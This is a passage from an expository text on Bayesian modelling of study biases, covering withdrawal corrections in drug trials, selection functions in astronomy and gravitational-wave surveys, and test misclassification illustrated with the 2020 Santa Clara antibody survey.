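| 26.7% (three times the baseline) | 36 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 0.17 |

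The death rate on the drug and the ratio between the groups both depend heavily on the assumption, but the difference is 3.9 points in every row. Withdrawn patients add the same amount to each group's death rate, so subtracting one rate from the other removes it. A physician who only needs the difference can therefore drop the baseline assumption, as long as the patients who withdrew from the two groups had the same risk. Lehmann notes that similar numbers in each group withdrew because of side effects, which is reassuring but does not guarantee that the patients themselves were similar.

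The correction also changes which effect is being estimated. The trial report counts patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped treatment, so its difference of 3.2 points is the effect of being assigned metoprolol. The corrected difference of 3.9 points is the effect of taking it. Withdrawal is a source of bias only when estimating the effect of taking the drug. A health service deciding whether to offer metoprolol may prefer the effect of assignment, since some of its own patients will also stop treatment. If the patients who withdrew differed from the rest, the 3.9 points apply only to the kind of patient who continues treatment.

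### Combining biases and studies

The mixing formula came from the Confidence Profile Method, which also combines evidence from several studies. Eddy begins with the likelihood for each study and puts the effective parameter where the population parameter would normally go. Averaging over the bias gives an adjusted likelihood:

L_i(θ) = ∫ p(x_i | θ, φ_i) p(φ_i) dφ_i

Here x_i stands for the data from study i and φ_i for its biases. Although the studies went wrong in different ways, each adjusted likelihood is a function of the same population parameter θ. The analyst can therefore apply Bayes' rule to one study after another, using each posterior as the next prior:

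p(θ | x_1, x_2) ∝ p(θ) × L_1(θ) × L_2(θ)

This product is correct only if the biases of the two studies are independent. If both studies used the same faulty test, the analyst has to multiply the likelihoods first and then average once over the shared error rate. Otherwise the calculation treats one unknown error rate as two independent ones, whose effects might cancel out. The version that Eddy and colleagues describe gives a joint distribution for all the parameters, including how their uncertainties are related.

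The method also allows for biases nested inside one another. Suppose a share c of the patients who withdrew from metoprolol got a similar drug from their own physicians. The death rate among withdrawn patients is then itself a mixture:

θ′_drug = (1 − φ)θ_drug + φ[cθ_drug + (1 − c)θ_base]

If c is one fifth, the estimated death rate on the drug is 5.2 per cent instead of 5.0. Each new bias changes only one term of the formula.

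Several studies can also be used together to estimate a quantity that none of them measured. Shachter, Eddy and colleagues (1987), in *A Heuristic Bayesian Approach to Knowledge Acquisition*, estimated the one-year death rate among heart-attack patients given t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. No study had followed such patients for a year. An advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration had just recommended against approving the drug, and one member said the available numbers did not justify a conclusion about survival.

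Other studies had measured parts of the path. In one trial, t-PA reopened the blocked artery in 78 of 118 patients, while an older drug, streptokinase, did so in 44 of 122. In another trial of patients given clot-dissolving drugs, 5 of the 93 whose artery reopened died, as did 6 of the 41 whose artery stayed blocked. Weighting these two death rates by how often t-PA did and did not reopen the artery gives an overall death rate of 8.5 per cent.

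The same calculation for streptokinase gives 11.3 per cent. But a review of many trials had found 412 deaths among 2,672 patients on streptokinase, or 15.4 per cent. The model used the same two death rates for both drugs, so fitting all the data together pushed those rates up, and the estimate for t-PA rose to 10.4 per cent. The estimate for conventional care was 19.1 per cent, so t-PA was better by 8.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A slower and more exact program gave a difference of 8 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

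This conclusion depends on the assumption that t-PA affects survival only by reopening arteries. If the drug also killed some patients by causing bleeding, the model would leave out those deaths. An analyst could add a parameter for this harm, which would make the result less certain. The quick version that Shachter and colleagues used did not yet model bias. They listed extensions it needed, including ones to account for errors in recording outcomes and departures from assigned treatment.

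### Putting the models before physicians

Few physicians could write down a mixture likelihood. Lehmann cites a survey of Danish physicians in which the median score on nine basic statistical questions was 2.4. He therefore built a program called THOMAS that constructed the model from a physician's description of a trial. It handled randomized trials comparing the effects of drugs on survival, and covered withdrawal, partial compliance, switching between treatments, loss to follow-up and errors of measurement.

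*End-User Construction of Influence Diagrams for Bayesian Statistics* (Lehmann and Shachter, 1993) describes a program in which a physician works with a patient-flow diagram, where a box for all the patients branches into a box for each treatment. When the physician indicates that some patients in a box have withdrawn, the program splits the box in two and replaces the group's death rate with a mixture of the baseline rate, for the withdrawn patients, and the population's rate on the drug, for the others. It then prompts the physician for prior beliefs about any new parameter, such as the withdrawal rate. Built-in rules prevent contradictions, such as entering outcomes for patients already marked as lost to follow-up.

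For the metoprolol trial, Lehmann set THOMAS to count the drug as worth its side effects if it added at least six months to life expectancy. Before correcting for withdrawals, the program calculated a gain of 1.04 years and recommended metoprolol. The correction lowered the estimated death rate on the drug from 5.7 to 4.5 per cent and raised its standard deviation from 0.9 to 3 percentage points. The mixing formula, with the placebo rate as baseline, gives 5.0 per cent and a standard error of only 1.1 points, so the program's result must also depend on other assumptions or on its approximate method of calculation.

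THOMAS made a complicated model easy to use, but physicians could easily miss an important assumption. When they marked patients as withdrawn, they automatically accepted that those patients had the baseline risk. Lehmann and Shachter report that a small number of clinicians used THOMAS as intended and found the diagram self-evident, though some disliked navigating the program. These findings concern ease of use and don't show whether the clinicians reached better conclusions.

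### Causal diagrams and the 2025 roadmap

Epidemiologists now often trace biases with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. These variables describe individual people, whereas most of Lehmann's diagram concerns parameters for whole groups. He connected the two levels by treating each parameter as the summary of a smaller diagram, in which a patient's initial state and treatment affect the patient's outcome.

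*Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for finding the biases to put in such a diagram. The researcher first describes the ideal trial that would answer the question, with an unlimited and representative sample, full adherence and no missing or incorrect data. Each difference between this trial and the real study reveals an assumption. The paper's example is a study of whether any breastfeeding in the first year reduces the risk of asthma at age six, which recruited 5,279 infants at immunization clinics in Melbourne.

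| Part of the trial | Ideal trial | Actual study | Nearest link in Lehmann's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | All newborns in Melbourne who could be breastfed | Infants aged 11 to 15 months whose guardians spoke English and consented | Selection |
| Assignment | Random | Families' own choices, adjusted for measured differences | Protocol design |
| Follow-up | Complete | Many families lost by age six | Implementation |
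| Feeding and asthma | Known feeding history, clinical diagnosis with lung tests | Parents' reports | Measurement reliability |

The roadmap has no counterpart to the reporter's credibility because it is written for researchers who have the data, whereas Lehmann's physician has only the published article.

In the second step, the researcher draws a diagram in which all the study's assumptions hold, and then adds arrows for plausible violations. For example, high blood pressure in pregnancy may affect both breastfeeding and a child's risk of asthma. Arrows from blood pressure to both create a path between breastfeeding and asthma that does not reflect any effect of breastfeeding. The study did not record blood pressure, so the researcher needs a bias parameter for that path.

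Loss to follow-up has a different structure. If breastfeeding and asthma both affect whether a family is still in the study when the child is six, the two can be associated among the remaining families even if neither affects the other. The bias comes from restricting the analysis to those families, and the diagram shows it as arrows from breastfeeding and asthma meeting at the variable for staying in the study.

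Some biases do not appear as misleading paths in the diagram. For example, if breastfeeding protects the children of English speakers more than other children, a study of English speakers will overestimate the effect for the whole city. Wijesuriya and colleagues list this bias and some forms of measurement error as limits of the diagrams. The researcher has to find these biases by comparing the study with the ideal trial.

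The third step corrects for all the biases together. In simulations with several biases at once, an ordinary analysis missed the true effect by about 51 per cent on average, on a logarithmic scale. Correcting a single bias usually left an error of about the same size, and correcting only the mistakes in asthma reports made the error ten times as large. Correcting all the biases together reduced it to 5 per cent, but this correction used the true values of the bias parameters, which were known because the data were simulated. In the real study, the joint correction made the estimated protective effect only slightly stronger.

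### Where the list should stop

The main objection to this approach is that someone can always suggest another bias, even though Lehmann drew on published catalogues and wanted as complete a set as possible. Each added bias needs a prior and usually makes the result less certain, so a critic could keep adding biases until the data hardly mattered.

Many biases have the same effect on the numbers. A physician's diagnosis may be wrong because an earlier opinion influenced it, or because the physician knew of the patient's exposure and searched more thoroughly for disease. Catalogues of bias list these separately, but Lehmann treats both as classification error, because the calculation depends on how often the records are wrong in each group, whatever the cause. The path from the population to the reported figure has only a few steps, so the number of parameters can stay small even as the catalogues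 grow.

Lehmann's other answer is to use knowledge of research methods and of the subject to remove biases that are irrelevant to the study. In the metoprolol trial, the record of deaths was complete, so the model can leave out a parameter for missed deaths. Wijesuriya and colleagues also give reasons for setting some biases aside. Recruiting at immunization clinics excluded infants who did not attend, but almost all infants in the region were immunized. The study also included babies who could not digest breast milk, but probably very few.

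Not every omission has such support. Wijesuriya and colleagues include high blood pressure as the only unmeasured common cause, and say that they chose it for illustration and that there may be others. This keeps the example manageable but doesn't show that the bias from the others is small, which a good reason for leaving them out would have to do.

Pruning also cannot help with biases nobody has thought of. Checking each link against the original report makes them easier to spot. Lehmann's summary of the metoprolol trial, for instance, does not mention the 424 patients without a definite or probable heart attack.

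## Putting selection into the likelihood

Lehmann calculated a sample's risk from the ages of its patients, reasoning from a known population to a sample. An analyst usually has to reason in the other direction, from the sample to the population. This requires a likelihood that accounts for how probable it is that each kind of case enters the data.

### The likelihood of a selected case

Suppose the values in the population follow p(y | θ), and a case with value y enters the data with probability S(y; φ). This is the selection function. The bias parameter φ might be the faintest brightness a telescope can detect, or the extra willingness of sick people to take a test. The probability that a case has the value y and also enters the data is the product of the two:

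p(y | θ) × S(y; φ)

Adding this up over all possible values gives the probability that a case enters the data at all:

Z(θ, φ) = ∫ p(y′ | θ) S(y′; φ) dy′

The analyst sees only the cases that entered, and therefore needs the probability of y given entry. By the definition of conditional probability, this is

p(y | included, θ, φ) = p(y | θ) S(y; φ) / Z(θ, φ)

*Modeling Selection Processes* (Betancourt, 2024) bases its treatment of selection on this formula. For n independent cases, the likelihood is the product of n such terms, so it is divided by Zⁿ. The likelihood depends on the shape of S but not its scale. If every case were half as likely to enter, S and Z would both halve and the likelihood would stay the same.

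### Why the divisor has to stay

Z changes with θ, because some populations lose more cases to selection than others. We therefore have to keep it in the likelihood, unlike the total in Bayes' rule, which we can drop because it is constant in θ.

*Accounting for sample selection in Bayesian analyses* (Hinton, Kim and Davis, 2017) gives an example that we can work out exactly. The brightnesses of some objects follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and a telescope records only those above 85. The selection function is 1 above this cut and 0 below it, so Z is the share of the bell curve above 85, which is 0.933 for the true population. Losing the faintest objects raises the mean of the recorded brightnesses to 101.4 and reduces their standard deviation to 8.8.

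For a sample of 100 recorded objects with exactly this average and spread, leaving out the divisor makes a population with mean 101.4 and standard deviation 8.8 about 12 times as likely as the true one. But that population would have 96.9 per cent of its objects above the cut, compared with 93.3 per cent for the true one. Dividing by Z for each of the 100 objects therefore favours the true population by a factor of (0.969/0.933)^100, or about 43, which makes it about 3.5 times as likely as the other. Hinton and colleagues fitted 100 simulated samples and also found that leaving out the divisor biased the estimates of both the mean and the standard deviation, and that including it removed the bias.

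### Counting the rejected cases

Sometimes the analyst knows how many cases selection removed, though not their values. Each rejected case contributes a factor of 1 − Z, the probability of not entering the data. With n accepted cases and R rejected ones, the likelihood becomes

∏ p(y_i | θ) S(y_i; φ) × (1 − Z)^R

Betancourt rearranges this to show what the extra information adds:

∏ [p(y_i | θ) S(y_i; φ) / Z] × Z^n (1 − Z)^R

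The product on the left is the likelihood we already had. The rest is, up to a constant, the binomial probability of accepting n cases out of n + R, so it gives direct evidence about the overall acceptance rate Z. Suppose the astronomer in the last example learns that the telescope missed seven objects. We would expect about seven misses under the true population and about three under its rival, so the count favours the true population by a further factor of about 5, which raises its advantage from 3.5 to about 17.

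March, Wolf and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian approach to truncated data sets*, call a sample censored if the number of missing cases is known and truncated if it is not. For a truncated sample, the analyst can treat R as another unknown and sum over its possible values. Cooper (2000), in *A Bayesian Method for Causal Modeling and Discovery Under Selection*, starts with a town of seven residents, four of whom are known to be missing from a clinic's records. With five yes-or-no facts about each resident, there are 2^20 (about a million) ways to fill in the missing facts. He then extends the method to an unknown number of missing residents by repeating the calculation for every possible population size.

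### Yes-or-no data

The calculation is much simpler when each case is either positive or negative. Let θ be the share of positives in the population, and suppose a positive case is ω times as likely to enter the data as a negative one. If negatives enter with probability s, positives enter with probability ωs. The share of positives among the recorded cases is then

q = ωsθ / [ωsθ + s(1 − θ)] = ωθ / (ωθ + 1 − θ)

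The rate s cancels, so the analyst needs only the relative inclusion rate ω. Solving for θ gives

θ = q / [q + ω(1 − q)]

The clinic that found 30 positives in 100 tests has q = 0.30. If infected patients were twice as likely to take the test, the best estimate of θ is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18. (We assume for now that the test makes no errors.)

| Relative inclusion rate ω | Best estimate of θ from 30 positives in 100 |
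|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

In Cooper's example, a clinic for people with fatigue sees a resident with probability 0.9 if they have fatigue and 0.01 if they do not, so ω is 90. If one resident in ten had fatigue, fatigued people would make up 91 per cent of the clinic's records.

The formula is easier to use with odds. Selection multiplies the odds of a positive by ω, so on the log-odds scale it just adds a constant. Writing logit q for log[q/(1 − q)], we have

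logit q = logit θ + log ω

This makes it easy to combine uncertainty about ω with random error. If ω is exactly 2 and the prior on logit θ is flat, the 95 per cent interval for θ runs from about 0.12 to 0.25. If the analyst instead thinks ω is about 2 but might be anywhere from 1 to 4, the interval widens to about 0.09 to 0.33. Finding 3,000 positives in 10,000 tests would narrow it only to 0.10 to 0.30, because the data determine q but not how its log odds divide between θ and ω.

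A constant ω also cancels when we subtract one group's log odds from another's. Suppose a disease affects 2 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers, and researchers recruit people with the disease at 100 times the rate of people without it. In their sample, 67 per cent of smokers and 50 per cent of non-smokers have the disease. Both figures are far above the population rates, but the odds of disease for smokers are still about twice those for non-smokers. Case-control studies, which recruit people according to whether they have a disease, depend on this cancellation. It fails if ω differs between the groups, for example because sick smokers are more reluctant than other patients to take part.

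Knowing the number of rejected cases can also help. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, and its records show that it tests 8 per cent of uninfected patients. Since 70 patients tested negative, about 875 are uninfected. This leaves about 125 infected patients, of whom the clinic tested 30, or 24 per cent. The estimates are therefore 0.125 for θ and 3 for ω. Without the total of 1,000, we could still estimate the number of uninfected patients, but the number of infected ones could be anything from 30 upwards.

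### Fixed cut-offs and gradual selection

A selection function can jump from 0 to 1 at a fixed value or rise gradually. *Variations in the Milky Way's Stellar Mass Function* (2026) uses a fixed cut-off, including only stars that look brighter than a set limit from Earth. A star that gives off 100 times as much light as another passes this limit at up to 10 times the distance, and so within 1,000 times the volume of space. The sample therefore overrepresents luminous stars, an effect called Malmquist bias after the astronomer Gunnar Malmquist, who described it in 1922.

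If the analyst doesn't know where a fixed cut-off lies, the data still rule out any cut-off above the smallest recorded value, because that case would not have been recorded. The likelihood is highest just below that value, where Z is smallest, so a single unusually low value can determine the estimate. Gradual selection makes an unexpected value improbable rather than impossible, and it also makes the posterior easier to compute, as Betancourt points out.

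Stiskalek, Desmond and Lavaux (2026), in *Two-rung ladder*, had to choose between a fixed and a gradual cut-off when they estimated the universe's rate of expansion from 394 nearby galaxies. They judged each galaxy's distance from the apparent brightness of its brightest red giant stars. Their catalogue combined observations from many Hubble Space Telescope programmes, so no single rule determined which galaxies were in it. The number of galaxies fell sharply near magnitude 26 (higher magnitudes are fainter), but a few were fainter still. A fixed cut-off at magnitude 26 would have given those fainter galaxies zero probability, and one beyond the faintest galaxy would have missed the sharp fall. They therefore let the probability of inclusion fall gradually with magnitude, and estimated the position and width of that fall along with the other unknowns.

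Their selection function does not account for 33 galaxies they removed that had no recorded redshift, all of them small companions in two nearby groups. They argue that removing these galaxies should not bias their brightness calibration, but acknowledge that it thins the sample at certain distances and that they did not test the effect.

### The baker's loaves

With yes-or-no data, the recorded cases cannot reveal ω, but the shape of continuous data can contain traces of selection. *The Poincaré Problem* illustrates this with a fictional story about the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who suspected his baker of selling underweight loaves. He weighed a loaf every day for a year and found that the weights followed a bell curve with a mean of 950 g, not the advertised 1,000 g, and a standard deviation of 50 g. The authorities warned the baker. The next year Poincaré's loaves averaged 1,000 g,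 but he complained again because the weights were now skewed, which suggested that the baker was making the same loaves as before and giving him the heaviest one on hand.

Suppose the baker picks up k loaves and hands over the heaviest. A loaf of weight y is the heaviest if the other k − 1 are all lighter, so

S(y) = F(y)^(k−1)

where F(y) is the share of loaves lighter than y. With k = 4, a 950 g loaf is the heaviest one time in eight, and a 1,000 g loaf about six times in ten. The divisor is 1/k, because the baker hands over one loaf in every k that he picks up. The likelihood of a loaf that Poincaré receives is therefore k p(y | θ) F(y)^(k−1). With k = 4, the average rises to about 1,000 g and the standard deviation falls to about 35 g.

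*The Poincaré Problem* simulates a year of loaves with k = 4 and estimates the mean, the standard deviation and k together. The posterior means are 940 g, 54 g and 5.5, compared with true values of 950 g, 50 g and 4. The posterior is wide and leaves a small probability that the baker is innocent. The skew is slight, and most of the curve lies within the variation expected from an honest baker whose loaves had the same mean and standard deviation.

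This inference is possible only because the model assumes that the weights of all the baker's loaves follow a bell curve. The observed distribution is proportional to p(y | θ)S(y), and many different pairs of p and S give the same product. If p could take any shape, the data would be perfectly consistent with an honest baker whose oven produced skewed weights. Heckman's selection model, common in economics, can also depend on an assumed bell curve.

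Poincaré has some evidence for his assumption, because he weighed the first year's loaves before the baker had any reason to select them, so they provide an estimate of p without selection. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) notes that the ratio of the observed distribution to the population's is proportional to the selection function. Dividing the second year's distribution by the first year's would therefore give S up to a constant, provided the loaves themselves had not changed, which the baker would presumably dispute.

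### Sources too faint to detect

Astronomers face selection and measurement error together. A telescope or detector gives a noisy reading d of a source's true value y, and the source enters the catalogue if the reading passes a threshold. Mandel, Farr and Gair (2018), in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*, derive the likelihood for this case:

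L(θ) = ∏ [∫ p(d_i | y) p(y | θ) dy] / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = ∫ P(detected | y) p(y | θ) dy

The numerator averages over the true values that could have produced each reading. P(detected | y) is the probability that a source with true value y gives a reading above the threshold, so Z is the share of all sources that the survey would detect. The numerator contains no selection factor, because detection depends only on the reading and every reading in the catalogue is above the threshold. *Bayesian Inference of the Tip of the Red Giant Branch* (2026) applies the same reasoning to stars selected by measured brightness. The factor for the cut equals 1 for each star in the sample, so the cut affects the result only through the expected number of stars that pass it under the model.

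Mandel and colleagues simulated a survey that detected 24 objects and missed 80 that were too faint. They treated the number and brightness of the missing objects as unknowns, and recovered both the distribution of true brightness and the expected total number of objects. An analyst who wants only the shape of the distribution can integrate out the expected total. With a prior proportional to one over that total, this gives the likelihood above.

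The same approach can include selection that occurs long before observation. When a star explodes and leaves behind a neutron star, the explosion gives the neutron star a kick. A hard kick can tear it away from a companion star, so surviving pairs tend to have had gentle kicks, while neutron stars found alone tend to have had hard ones. O'Shaughnessy (2026), in *Selection-aware inference of supernova kicks*, therefore defines Z as the probability that a system both survives as the type under study and is detected.

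### Measuring the selection function with simulated signals

Astronomers can often measure the selection function by testing their own instruments. Gravitational-wave detectors pick up faint ripples in space from events such as merging black holes. To find out which events the searches miss, researchers add simulated signals, called injections, to the detectors' data and run the usual search programs.

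In *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns*, Essick, Coughlin and colleagues (2025) describe a campaign covering May 2023 to January 2024. They generated 433,157,717 simulated signals, set aside those too weak to have a realistic chance of detection, and injected the remaining 3,974,400. The searches recovered 476,415, so Z for the simulated population is about 0.11 per cent out of all the signals generated.

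The real population may differ from the simulated one, and Z has to be calculated for every candidate θ. Essick and colleagues avoid a new campaign for each candidate by reweighting the recovered signals:

Z(θ) ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(y_j | θ) / p_sim(y_j)

Here N is the number of signals generated, p_sim is the distribution they came from, and the sum covers only the recovered signals. If a candidate population has twice as many heavy black holes as the simulated one, each recovered signal from a heavy black hole counts double. If the two populations differ greatly, the estimate becomes imprecise and can distort the posterior. It is also wrong, without any warning, if the candidate includes a kind of source that nobody simulated, because there are no signals of that kind to reweight.

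Injections into real data also reveal effects that a simple model of the detector would miss. The recovery rate varied by at least 20 per cent over the day and was highest in the middle of the North American night, probably because people near the detectors make less noise then. It also had a weekly cycle, which matches the regular Tuesday maintenance.

Other researchers can reuse the published injections, as *Spectral sirens cosmology from binary black holes populations with sharper mass features* (2026) does to study the expansion of the universe. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), a population analysis since followed by *GWTC-5.0* (2026), says that few sources of potential bias remain because selection is well measured. This claim concerns selection at the initial detection. Essick and Farah showed that an analysis can often ignore later choices about which detected objects to follow up.

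Some surveys have no injections. *Forward model of the Gaia DR3 selection function* (2026) estimates the selection function of the Gaia space telescope's star catalogue from the catalogue itself and the telescope's planned pattern of sky scans. It argues for including the selection function in the inference instead of discarding stars until the sample looks complete.

### Common mistakes

Some analysts multiply the likelihood by S(y) and leave out the divisor. If S is known and the values are exact, the result is the same as if they had ignored selection, because S(y_i) is a fixed number that does not involve θ. If S is unknown, the likelihood is highest when S is as large as possible for every recorded case, so the analyst will tend to conclude that nothing was left out.

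When readings are noisy, the extra factor does affect the result, because it goes inside the average over true values. Mandel and colleagues tested a likelihood with this factor and no divisor on simulated pairs of neutron stars. The bias was noticeable but smaller than the random error with 10 detections, and several times the random error with 100.

Even with the correct divisor, the extra factor counts selection twice. Loredo, in *Accounting for Source Uncertainties in Analyses of Astronomical Survey Data*, explains the error with a detector that counts particles of light and reports a source if the count is high enough. Suppose the threshold is five, and a source that would give four on average happens to give six. The probability of a count of six is 0.104. Since a count of six always leads to detection, 0.104 is also the probability of detecting the source with that count. An analyst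 who multiplies by the source's overall chance of detection, 0.371, wrongly gets 0.039.

The extra factor lowers the likelihood of faint sources more than that of bright ones. A source that would give eight particles on average is 1.2 times as likely as the fainter source to have produced the count of six, but the extra factor raises this ratio to 2.8. Loredo simulated surveys of icy bodies beyond Neptune, increasing the number of objects from 100 to 1,000. Estimates with the extra factor settled on the wrong answer, while those from the correct likelihood approached the truth. He admits making the same mistake in an early analysis of particles from a supernova.

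A detection factor belongs in the numerator if the remaining term is the probability of the data given detection. In the example, that probability is 0.104/0.371, and multiplying it by 0.371 gives 0.104. To avoid counting selection twice, O'Shaughnessy sets out both ways of writing the calculation.

Another mistake is to apply the threshold to true values when it acted on noisy readings. Suppose a detector requires a signal strength of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A source with a true strength of 9 then has a 16 per cent chance of detection, but an analyst who applies the threshold to the true strength sets that chance to zero. Essick and Fishbach (2023), in *DAGnabbit! Ensuring Consistency between Noise and Detection in Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, tested the effect of this mistake on a simulated catalogue of 65 neutron-star mergers. The analysis underestimated the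 chance of detecting distant mergers, so to account for those in the catalogue, it greatly overestimated how fast mergers become more common with distance.

Analysts disagree more about whether they can fit the distribution of detected sources first and correct for selection afterwards. *Accounting for selection biases in population analyses* (2024) argues that this works if the detected distribution has a known form whose parameters can be converted to the population's. For example, if the population and the selection function are both bell curves, so is their product. The article agrees that when no such form exists, fitting the population's own form to the detected sources and then dividing by S gives a biased answer.

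Essick and Fishbach show that the method can fail when readings are noisy, even with bell curves. In one of their examples, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of detection follows a bell curve centred on a reading of zero with a standard deviation of 2. If every source has a true value of −2, the detected readings average −1.6, because readings closer to zero are more likely to be detected. An analyst who fits the detected sources' true values but ignores how selection affected the noise will conclude that they are all −1.6. Dividing by the chance of detection cannot correct this, since there is only one value to reweight. The error is small if the noise is slight or if all the sources are about equally easy to detect.

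## Putting measurement and reporting errors into the likelihood

So far we have assumed that the clinic's test makes no errors. Real tests miss some infections and raise false alarms, people forget or conceal things when they answer questions, and witnesses can be wrong. The learner sees only a record of the true value, which may be wrong, so the likelihood has to include the probability of that record given each possible true value.

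### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a test is positive for an infected person, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it is negative for an uninfected one. Positive results come from infected people whom the test detects and from uninfected people whom it wrongly flags. The rate of positives is therefore

q = θSe + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Here q is the effective parameter, and Se and Sp are the bias parameters. Solving for the infection rate gives

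θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the clinic's test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Its 30 positives in 100 then give an estimated infection rate of 29.4 per cent. The correction is small because the test misses about three infections and produces three or four false positives, which nearly cancel out. But if the clinic had found only 6 positives in 100, the estimate would be 1.2 per cent, and about five of the six would be false positives.

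The divisor, Se + Sp − 1, measures how well the test separates the two groups. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that is positive equally often in infected and uninfected people. If both error rates equal φ, the divisor is 1 − 2φ, the same factor by which the three-year-old's mix-ups shrank the difference between the two coins.

### Why the formula can give a negative answer

Suppose a survey finds 15 positives in 1,000 people, using a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The formula gives an infection rate of −0.6 per cent. Even if nobody were infected, we would expect 20 false positives, and chance could easily produce 15 instead. The formula fails because it treats the observed rate as exactly q.

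A Bayesian calculation instead considers only possible infection rates, from 0 to 1, and works out how probable 15 positives would be under each:

p(15 positives | θ) ∝ q^15 (1 − q)^985

q is at least 0.02 at any infection rate, so the likelihood is highest at θ = 0 and falls as θ increases. With a flat prior, there is a 95 per cent probability that the infection rate is below about 0.9 per cent.

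### The Santa Clara survey

In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, a sign of past infection. Fifty (1.5 per cent) tested positive. After adjusting for differences in sex, ethnicity and zip code between the participants and the county, the team estimated that 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12 to 0.2 per cent of those it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5 to 1 per cent from places with outbreaks.

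Gelman and Carpenter (2020) showed in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* how much the result depended on the test's specificity. The table gives the formula's results for the survey's 50 positives, with a sensitivity of 0.80.

| Specificity | False positives expected if nobody were infected | Estimated infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 0.995 | 17 | 1.3% |
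| 0.990 | 33 | 0.6% |
| 0.985 | 50 | 0.0% |
| 0.980 | 67 | −0.6% |

The evidence about specificity came from 401 samples known to contain no antibodies, of which 399 tested negative. That suggests a specificity of 0.995, but a test with a specificity of only 0.985 would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. For sensitivity, 103 of 122 samples known to contain antibodies tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter combined these validation data with the survey in a single likelihood:

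q^50 (1 − q)^3280 × Sp^399 (1 − Sp)^2 × Se^103 (1 − Se)^19

With flat priors on all three unknowns, the 95 per cent interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8 per cent. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) fitted the same model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and obtained 0.09 to 1.8 per cent.

A small increase in specificity raises the estimated infection rate by (1 − θ)/(Se + Sp − 1) times that increase, while a small increase in sensitivity lowers it by θ/(Se + Sp − 1) times the increase. At an infection rate θ of 1 per cent, a small change in specificity therefore moves the estimate 99 times as far as an equal change in sensitivity. In the Santa Clara data, uncertainty about specificity contributes a standard error of about 0.41 percentage points to the estimate, and uncertainty about sensitivity contributes only 0.05. Chance variation in the survey contributes 0.25 points,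 and it is the only one of the three that testing more residents would have reduced.

Bendavid's team soon published more validation data from 13 studies of specificity, which found 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. In *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman pooled these studies and got an interval of 0.7 to 1.9 per cent for the infection rate, which excludes zero. But pooling assumes that specificity was the same everywhere. Seven of the studies found no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six found 16 in 912, or 1.8 per cent. If the survey's own testing resembled those six studies, false positives could account for all 50 of its positives.

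Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study have its own sensitivity and specificity, drawn from a common distribution. When their prior allowed large differences between studies, the interval was 0 to 16 per cent. The upper end was so high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, which left open the possibility that the survey's test had missed nearly all infections. With a prior concentrated on modest differences, the interval was 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the survey did not provide strong evidence about how many people had been infected. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, also estimated the test's error rates and the infection rate together, and found lower infection rates than the original report.

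The dispute was about how the sample was weighted as well as about the test. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the Santa Clara team's revised estimates as 1.2 per cent before weighting the participants to match the county and 2.8 per cent afterwards. More than half of the higher figure therefore came from the weighting. Gelman and Carpenter considered the weighting questionable because it left out age and relied on noisy weights.

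### Errors that differ between groups

When comparing two groups, we also need to know whether the errors are the same in both. If they are, subtracting one group's rate of positives from the other's gives

q₁ − q₀ = (Se + Sp − 1)(θ₁ − θ₀)

so the errors shrink the difference but cannot reverse it, provided the test is better than useless. If the error rates differ between the groups, this no longer holds. The table shows 1,000 workers exposed to a chemical, 200 of whom have a disease, and 1,000 unexposed workers, 100 of whom have it.

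| What the records capture | Exposed: ill / well | Unexposed: ill / well | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 200 / 800 | 100 / 900 | 2.0 |
| 80% of cases in both groups | 160 / 840 | 80 / 920 | 2.0 |
| 80% of cases in both groups, and 5% of well people as ill | 200 / 800 | 125 / 875 | 1.6 |
| 90% of exposed cases, 60% of unexposed cases | 180 / 820 | 60 / 940 | 3.0 |
| 60% of exposed cases, 90% of unexposed cases | 120 / 880 | 90 / 910 | 1.3 |

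The chemical's effect will seem too large if doctors look harder for disease in exposed workers, and too small if the company's own doctors overlook cases among those workers.

Höfler, Venz and colleagues (2018) warn in *Writing a discussion section* that measurement error can strengthen an association, although it is commonly believed always to weaken one. In their example, a study of depression and lung cancer will overstate the link if cancer patients are more likely than others to report symptoms of depression they do not have. Errors in both variables can also create an association by themselves, for instance if some people with either condition deny both in a questionnaire.

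Reporting errors can affect a study's conclusions even when their rates are the same for everyone. *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Misclassified Binary Data* (Song, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 20,115 married women in Indian cities, 17 per cent of whom reported violence by their husbands in the past year. An analysis that assumed all answers were accurate linked women's employment to more reports of violence. When the model treated the rates of false denials and false reports as unknown, the evidence for this link became much weaker, particularly at lower quantiles of the underlying tendency to report violence. The model gives all women the same two error rates, so it does not test whether employed women are more willing to disclose violence.

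### Four unknowns and two observed rates

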